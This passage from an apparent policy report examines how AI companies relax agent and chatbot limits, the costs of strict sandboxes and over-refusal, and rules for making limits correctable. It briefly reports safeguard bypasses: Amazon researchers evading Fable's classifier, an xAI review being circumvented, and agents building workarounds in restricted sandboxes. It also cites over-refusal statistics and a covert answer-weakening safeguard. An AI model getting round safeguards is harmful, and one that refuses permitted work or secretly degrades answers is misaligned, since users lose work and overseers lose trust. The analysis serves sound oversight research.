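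The company also had commercial reasons to relax its restrictions. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported in March that Bing had recently reached 100 million daily users. On 4 May, Microsoft dropped the waiting list and opened the chatbot to anyone with a Microsoft account, citing "tremendous customer adoption" (Microsoft, 2023). By early June it had also dropped the account requirement, though with a drawback for people who didn't sign in. The April document had listed both the waiting list and the account requirement as safeguards. Microsoft removed or weakened three of its published safeguards within about two months, though it had always described the waiting list as temporary.

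The first increase looks like a concession to users, because Microsoft made it before claiming any improvement. The later increases look more like planned loosening, partly in response to demand. The two explanations are hard to separate because better quality and commercial interest were both reasons to allow longer chats. If Microsoft had found that 20-turn conversations went wrong more often and had lowered the cap despite complaints, that would have been much stronger evidence that it set the cap mainly on quality.

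### Biases in the record

The table of rollbacks can't show how often limits fail, because it leaves out nearly all the limits that held. A company has little reason to announce that a limit is still in place. Suppose a company has ten limits. It loosens three, after 20, 60 and 100 days, and the other seven are still in force after 400 days. The average life of a limit is 60 days if we count only the three rollbacks. Counting all ten limits gives a combined 2,980 days in force and three rollbacks, or about one rollback for every 990 days.

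Recording only the approval requests that a rollback removes also misses any new limits introduced with it. When auto mode became the default, Anthropic described a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, including sending code or passwords to outside services. A user who wants such an upload has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Outsiders also watch policy texts more closely than code. Few people compare versions of the software that enforces a limit, and some of it runs only on the company's servers. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found 174 feature flags, or remote switches, that let Anthropic change how Cowork behaves without sending users a new version. Developers use such flags for many purposes, so most of the 174 may be unrelated to safety. But if Anthropic used one to widen an agent's access, there might be no release note or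 changed file for anyone to find.

The official record is incomplete even for a limit that affected millions of people. In its March 2023 release notes, Microsoft described Bing's cap as rising from 6 turns to 10, omitting the intermediate step to 8. Users noticed that step because Bing displayed the limit beside each reply. Sandbox rules have no such display, so outsiders could miss changes to them. If companies loosened 20 written rules and 20 coded ones, but outsiders noticed 15 of the written changes and only two of the coded ones, written rules would appear far more fragile than code even though companies had loosened the same number of each.

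Companies may also put temporary limits where they can easily change them. Microsoft expected to raise its cap when it introduced it, so setting it as a number in its own software made sense. Google made its weapons pledge in public, presumably because it wanted its employees to believe the pledge would last. If the pledge lasted longer than the cap, the difference may come from what each company intended rather than from the layer that held the limit. A fair test would compare the same rule in two layers under the same pressure, and no pair of rows in the table comes close to that.

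Better safeguards can also justify a rollback, and may have done so for Bing's longer chats and Claude Code's auto mode. Only the auto mode row has a published comparison of protection before and after the change. The day counts in the other rows show how long each rule lasted, but they don't measure how long users were safe.

### How little developers disclose

The AI Agent Index gives an idea of how much of the record is missing. It describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, all widely used or otherwise significant and able to carry out general tasks with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues collected 45 pieces of information on each, such as its developer, tools, approval requirements and safety tests. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents.

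The researchers found no information for 227 of all 1,350 entries, or about 17%. Eight of the 45 questions concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries for those questions (56%) were empty across the 30 agents. The empty share was 66% for agents that businesses use to automate their workflows, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat-based agents.

| Safety information | Agents out of 30 |
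|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Safety document specific to the agent | 4 |

Developers of more autonomous agents did not disclose much more. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. They may have tested the other nine without publishing the results. Every developer had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

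For the 21 agents without a documented sandbox, an outsider relying on public information can't tell whether one exists, and so wouldn't notice if the developer removed it. Gaps in documentation also affect which companies appear in a list of rollbacks. Seven of the eleven rows above concern Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the companies that publish most about safety. Claude Code was the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety fields, and it also has one of the best-documented rollbacks. Moonshot AI and Manus, a general-purpose agent, had information in only one field each, so their absence from the list isn't evidence that they keep their limits longer.

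The index favours prominent products, leaves out specialised ones, and may miss documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. It is also poor at showing changes over time. Only nine fields from the 2024 edition stayed the same in the next one, so most answers can't be compared between the two.

### Patterns that survive these objections

The evidence does not support ranking the layers by how long their limits lasted, because the sample is too small, the products differ too much in age, and outsiders see too little of what happens in code.

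Other conclusions need less complete evidence, because one clear case is enough to prove that something can happen. xAI took a week to exempt a model from a written threshold, and OpenAI took 18 days to offer a connection that its customers could not have switched on themselves. These cases show that a limit can end within a month, whether it is a published number or a restriction built into the product.

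In all eleven rows, the company that loosened the limit could do so without outside consent. This fits the argument that a limit is safer when an independent party has to agree to its removal. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the limits outsiders can study are ones AI companies set for themselves. If few limits require outside consent, few rollbacks of those limits would appear here even if they were rolled back at the same rate as the others.

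Partial rollbacks seem to be more common than complete ones. Only three rows involve a deletion, all in written policies, and two of those left a narrower rule in place. Deletions of public pledges are also the easiest rollbacks to spot, so the true share of deletions may be even lower, though it could be higher if deletions in code have gone unnoticed.

The last column shows no case of a company deliberately restoring the original limit after loosening it. Missing evidence is less of a problem here, because users complain when a popular product suddenly does less. Microsoft heard about its accidental cut from eight turns to six within a day, and Codex users complained when their internet switch disappeared. A deliberate return to a stricter limit in a widely used product would probably have drawn similar public complaints. A change to a confidential contract or a list of vetted customers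 might draw fewer, and several of the rollbacks are less than a year old, so their companies may still reverse them.

### Data for a proper estimate

To estimate how long limits last, researchers would need a list of limits drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. For each limit, they would record when it took effect, every later change, and the last date someone confirmed it was still in force. They could then divide the number of rollbacks by the total time the limits had been in place, as in the example of the ten limits, and compare the rates between layers. Companies would have to supply much of this information, in three forms.

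Version histories would show when code and policies changed. Researchers could start with the code that is already public. Seven of the 30 agents in the index, including Codex, have scaffolding that anyone can read, and Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox. Public code does not show changes that a company makes on its own servers, so to document those, the company would have to publish a dated log of the switches that affect an agent's access.

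Dated records of default settings would show which customers a change had reached and when. Anthropic made auto mode the default for some customers in August 2026 and planned to extend the change to Enterprise customers and cloud platforms in the coming month. Its October update still described the change for Enterprise organisations as upcoming, so a study that gave the rollback a single date would be wrong for some of those customers. A count of how many people kept the old setting would also help.

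A log of exceptions would show the rollbacks that outsiders are least likely to see. Every quarter, a company could publish how many customers it had exempted from each limit, without naming them. Anthropic already counts how many Claude Code sessions start with approvals turned off, so such a record is feasible for at least some limits. The log should also include the requests that the company refused, because a limit's age is little evidence that it can withstand commercial pressure if no customer ever asked to remove it.

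## What a mistaken limit costs and how limits can be made correctable

Some limits should be removed, for example because they block harmless work or guard against a weakness that newer models no longer have. Counting every rollback as a loss misses these cases. A mistaken limit causes losses until somebody corrects it, and whatever makes a limit durable can increase those losses.

### What stricter environments cost coding agents

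Restrictions on files, network access and user rights have drawbacks even when nobody has made a mistake. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured these in *Permission Denied* by testing twelve coding agents under three levels of restriction. Their test, Boundary-Bench, adds security restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Each agent combined a model with scaffolding, usually from the same developer. Each attempted every task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

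- At the control level, the agent had full administrator rights, an open network connection and permission to change any file.
- At the "non-root" level, it worked as an ordinary user, with the network and files still open.
- At the "NIST-derived high" level, based on a US government catalogue of security controls, it also had tighter limits on its privileges. It could reach little beyond 205 approved domains and could write only to a small set of folders.

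The operating system enforced the restrictions, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit only when a command failed.

All twelve agents succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level, but the size of these changes varied widely. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, while its average cost per task rose from about $0.52 to $1.39. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18 points, while its cost rose by two cents to about $0.17. A company that picks a model by its score in an unrestricted environment may therefore pick the wrong one for its own network.

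The strictest level made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, and the remaining restrictions lowered it another 1.8 percentage points. This split might have been different if the researchers had added the restrictions in another order.

Agents rarely gave up when a restriction got in their way, and more often ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest restrictions. Its success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The median cost roughly tripled on both, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a missing tool from its source code. A company that tracked only whether its agents finished their work would miss much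 of what the restrictions cost.

The additional failures were also fairly predictable. Terminal-Bench includes a reference solution for each task, and the researchers checked which of these still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where the solution still worked, success barely changed. Another 32 tasks needed a different solution, and these accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. Before tightening a sandbox, a company could similarly rerun a sample of finished jobs under the new rules to see which ones break.

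Boundary-Bench measures the losses that restrictions cause but not the harm they prevent, so a large loss doesn't show that a limit is mistaken. The losses may also be higher than in ordinary programming, because Terminal-Bench normally lets agents change their environment freely. Telling agents about the restrictions in advance might save some money, since they made an average of 10.5 blocked requests in each run where they met the network barrier.

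### Safeguards that block security work

People who defend computer systems have to study attacks, so their requests to a model can look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models studied, all released in 2024, either refused or gave answers too vague to use for 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 43.8% for prompts about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them).

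Wording strongly affected how often the models refused. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of prompts without that claim. When the researchers removed the claim of permission, the refusal rate for the same prompts fell to 13.7%.

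Suspicion of users who claim authorisation has some basis, since attackers make the same claim and a model can't verify it. Vetted access programmes address this by checking the customer outside the conversation. The study tested old models, so its figures don't describe current refusal rates. But the researchers' concern about agents still applies, because a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent working alone may skip the step and leave a system exposed.

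More recent complaints concern the safeguards on hosted models. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". It cites Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models. Hugging Face's usual hosted model refused to help analyse the attack, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. Talos recommends that security teams keep such a model as a fallback, or run one themselves with safeguards they control.

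This is an opinion piece with a second-hand account of the incident, but other security specialists have the same complaint. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports it from people who test defences by attacking them, as well as from network defenders.

A user who moves to an unrestricted model also loses the safeguards that were working. The original developer can no longer screen that user's requests, just as Claude Code's classifier can't check the actions of a user who has switched to bypass mode. The developer may also lose revenue. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. One founder's remark doesn't establish how many customers left,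 but it illustrates how rigid safeguards can create commercial pressure.

### ChatGPT's name filter

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that several other names had the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been imprisoned for bribery.

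A hard-coded filter on the model's output appears to have caused the errors. Because it matched only the name, it blocked true statements as well as false ones and affected everyone who shared a name with the person OpenAI had in mind. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone could also deliberately interrupt a conversation by hiding a blocked name in faint text in an image.

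OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days of the publicity. The block on Brian Hood's name was already in place in mid-2023 and lasted well over a year. Removing a name from a filter is probably quick, which suggests that Hood's name stayed there for reasons other than engineering. OpenAI had a clear legal reason to keep the block, and the other people called Brian Hood were few, scattered and unlikely to know why ChatGPT had stopped.

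### The Claude Fable 5 reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model reserved for vetted partners, but Anthropic added classifiers to flag risky requests. When a classifier flagged a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic used a different safeguard for requests for help with building the most advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original description. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

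Researchers objected within hours. According to Goldman, the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that the policy would strengthen the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic ended the secrecy and the deliberate weakening of answers but kept the restriction. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model with a notice, as cybersecurity requests do. Developers who connect to Fable directly receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to take over. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction completely.

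The correction was probably fast largely because of where Anthropic had put the limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, describes the hidden version as a "runtime modification", meaning Anthropic applied it while the model was handling a request. Nothing in Fable's main weights had to change. Anthropic also had a working system for sending flagged requests to Opus, which it could use for one more category. If it had trained Fable to give weak answers on the subject, the correction would have required more training and testing.

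Anthropic warned that, after the correction, the visible version of the safeguard might flag more harmless requests while its engineers refined it. The company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly.

Secrecy would also have made mistakes harder to find. Users can complain about a refusal, but if they receive a poor answer, they may think the model is bad at the task. Critics could respond within a day because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, though only in a paragraph of a 319-page document.

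### Correcting the biology classifier

Anthropic took much longer to correct another of Fable's safeguards. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that it knew were harmless, because the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. In the company's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

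Anthropic had reversed the hidden safeguard by changing what happened after a classifier flagged a request, but for biology it had to change which requests the classifier flagged. It rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. Fable still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so professional biologists can't yet rely on it.

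Users were affected for about 40 of the 59 days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both until 1 July because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

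According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could do equally well. If so, government pressure made an already broad limit more mistaken. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness, but government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

Safeguards that rarely intervene on average can still intervene often for some users. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But when it ran Fable on Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of attempts triggered a safeguard and finished with Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos, which has the same weights without those safeguards. In Boundary-Bench, Opus handled 29.9% of Fable's requests. Some Terminal-Bench tasks resemble security work, so most programmers would probably see fewer interventions, but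 a security team might see more.

Anthropic has continued to reduce how often its safeguards intervene. In September 2026 it said that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, the next version, flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, although Anthropic set a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable. Fable 5.1's safeguards still intervene more often than Claude Opus 5's.

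The narrower biology classifier counts as a rollback under the definition used here. There are also good reasons to see it as a correction, since Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it would narrow them, and it reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. However, it gave a figure only for the drop in interventions, not for the harmful requests that each version misses. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient rule.

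### The trade-off as a formula

A simple formula shows how the cost of a mistake grows with delay:

rigidity cost = q × h × D

Here q is the chance that the limit is mistaken, h is the harm a mistaken limit does each day, and D is the number of days before somebody corrects it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a limit has a 10% chance of being mistaken and would cause $10,000 of harm a day if it were. If the company can correct it in one day, the expected cost is 0.1 × $10,000 × 1, or $1,000. If new approval rules make the limit harder to change, so that correcting it takes 90 days, the expected cost rises by $89,000, to $90,000.

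The same approval rules also protect the limit if it is sound. Suppose they raise its chance of surviving a year from 7% to 54%, as in the earlier example of monthly reviews. The limit has a 90% chance of being sound, so the chance that the rules prevent a wrongful removal is 0.9 × 0.47, or about 42%. They are worth $89,000 only if losing a sound limit would cost more than about $210,000.

More generally, the loss at which extra durability starts to pay is:

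[q ÷ (1 − q)] × h × (added days of delay) ÷ (added chance of survival)

| Chance that the limit is mistaken | Days to correct it under the new rules | Loss at which the rules start to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | About $19,000 |
| 10% | 30 | About $69,000 |
| 10% | 90 | About $210,000 |
| 50% | 90 | About $1.9 million |

The table keeps the same survival figures in every row, although a shorter delay might protect a limit less. The table suggests that companies should make a limit hard to change when they are confident it is right. For example, few people have a legitimate reason to let an agent post passwords on a public website, so a ban on that can safely be slow to change. A new, untested limit is a poor candidate for such protection, so a company could leave it easy to correct for the first few months and make it harder to change after seeing what it blocks.

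D is measured from when a mistaken limit begins to do harm, not from when somebody complains. With the name filter, most of the delay came before the complaints became public. A company can therefore reduce D by telling users when a limit has stopped something and giving them a way to report mistakes, without making the limit easier to remove.

The formula also adds together losses that fall on different people. A company that counts only its own losses, and ignores the harm to strangers from removing a sound limit, will protect too few limits.

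### Rules for changing limits

A good rule lets a company correct mistakes quickly without making it equally easy to give in to a customer. Every rule in the table lets somebody override it.

| Rule | How it protects a limit | Who could still override it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator lock | Staff cannot loosen the setting themselves | The customer's administrators; the developer, by changing the software |
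| Category that a classifier never approves | A user cannot talk the classifier into allowing the action | The user, by leaving the mode; the developer, by rewriting the category |
| Several approvers | One person cannot remove the limit alone | Whoever appoints the approvers or writes the approval rule |
| Waiting period | A short-lived demand may pass before the change takes effect | Whoever can shorten the period or declare an emergency |
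| Expiry date on exceptions | The limit returns unless somebody acts | Whoever can renew the exception |
| Public notice | Outsiders can object | The company, by publishing the notice and going ahead |
| Outside assessors | Independent people can see internal changes | The company's management, which makes the decision and grants the access |

### Administrator locks and fixed categories

An administrator's lock is most useful if it still applies after users have turned off their own safeguards. According to Anthropic, a rule that forbids an action in Claude Code applies in every mode, including bypass mode. Administrators can also disable auto mode for a whole organisation. Since version 2.1.251, a session already running in auto mode leaves it as soon as the new setting reaches the session. In older versions, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended.

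A lock can also protect customers when the developer changes a default. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts ordinary programming sessions in auto mode on every plan, including the Enterprise plans that Anthropic had initially excluded. An organisation that has set manual approval as its default keeps it. Administrators who are happy with a product's current default therefore have a reason to write it into their settings, even though doing so changes nothing immediately.

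How much a lock disrupts legitimate work depends on how quickly an administrator responds. If a programmer needs an exception on Friday evening and the only administrator returns on Monday, a harmless task may wait three days.

A user can correct many of the Claude Code classifier's mistaken blocks in seconds by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who wants the agent to "force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) must also name the branch. The approval normally covers only that one action, so the rule stays in place and the classifier will block the next one.

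Users can't clear every block in this way. According to Anthropic, some categories, such as sending passwords to an outside service, stay blocked whatever the user writes, and organisations can add their own. A user at the keyboard can run a wrongly blocked command themselves, but if the agent is working overnight with no user present, the same mistake could delay the work by several hours.

To judge whether such a category is too broad, a company needs to know how often it blocks harmless actions. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from any mistaken ones.

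### Approvals, delays and expiry dates

Companies could require fewer approvals for a temporary exception than for a permanent change. For example, one engineer on duty might be allowed to suspend a limit for a single customer for 48 hours, while a permanent change would need approval from both the product manager and the head of security. The customer can then get back to work the same day if the limit is mistaken, and an exception requested because of a sales deadline will expire without changing the general rule.

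Such exceptions suit limits on actions that people can undo. An agent could easily send out a confidential file within forty-eight hours, and restoring the limit afterwards wouldn't bring the file back. For actions that can't be undone, the company should require the second approval before it allows even a short exception.

The software also has to enforce the approval rule. At xAI, someone got around a review process to edit Grok's prompt. A system that blocks every edit until a second person approves it would have made that harder. Senior management could still replace an approver who keeps refusing, so the protection is stronger when the approver answers to someone else, such as an independent board.

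Waiting periods work best when they apply only to loosening a limit. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw needs to tighten a limit at once. Anthropic can already turn auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions ask for manual approval. Before loosening a limit, a company could wait 30 days and publish its reasons and test results in the meantime. In the example above, a 30-day correction would have an expected rigidity cost of $30,000, which may be acceptable for a sound limit on something serious but is too much for a minor limit.

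Any waiting period needs an exception for emergencies, since a mistaken limit might be blocking urgent medical or security work. That exception is also the easiest way around the rule. If the sales team can declare an emergency, it may soon do so whenever it risks losing a large customer. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the sale should decide whether there is an emergency, and the exception should be temporary.

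If a limit expires after a year, the people who want to keep it have to get it approved again, whereas if an exception expires, that burden falls on the people who want the looser rule. A limit can instead have a review date, when the company checks what the limit has blocked but leaves it in force unless the evidence justifies a change. People can keep renewing a temporary exception, so the company should record each renewal and require more senior approval after the first few.

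### Disclosure laws

California and New York have passed laws that make some changes more visible. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own framework.

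New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Under SB 53, a company can't quietly ignore a promise in its framework, but it can still weaken the promise and explain why. It has 30 days after making the change to tell the public, so the change may already be in force when outsiders read about it. A company can also keep its most specific promises out of the legal document, as Anthropic did in California.

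Both laws concern severe risks and barely address an agent's everyday permissions. A change to an approval prompt or sandbox setting would probably not require notice unless the developer's framework relied on that prompt or setting. Customers who want notice of such changes would have to ask for it in their contracts.

Publicity can also get a bad limit removed sooner. The Fable 5 safeguard lasted about a day after Anthropic disclosed it, because researchers outside the company saw a problem that its own staff had missed or accepted. A useful notice would therefore cover new limits as well as loosened ones and list what each limit is expected to block.

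### Assessors inside the companies

Some changes, such as an exception for one customer or a switch on the company's servers, never appear in a published document. An outside assessor with access to internal systems is more likely to notice them.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

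These assessors can examine evidence that the companies don't publish, including how often a classifier blocks harmless requests and how many harmful ones it misses. That would help them tell whether a company changed a limit to fix a mistake or to satisfy customers. How much they learn about agent permissions depends on what each agreement covers. Exceptions for individual customers may fall outside it, or the company may treat them as confidential.

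The assessors also have no power to stop a change. Management can loosen the limit despite a critical report, or decline to renew the arrangement when it ends. The assessors' influence comes mainly from what they can publish, so a redaction or a long delay would weaken it most when the disputed change is already reaching customers.
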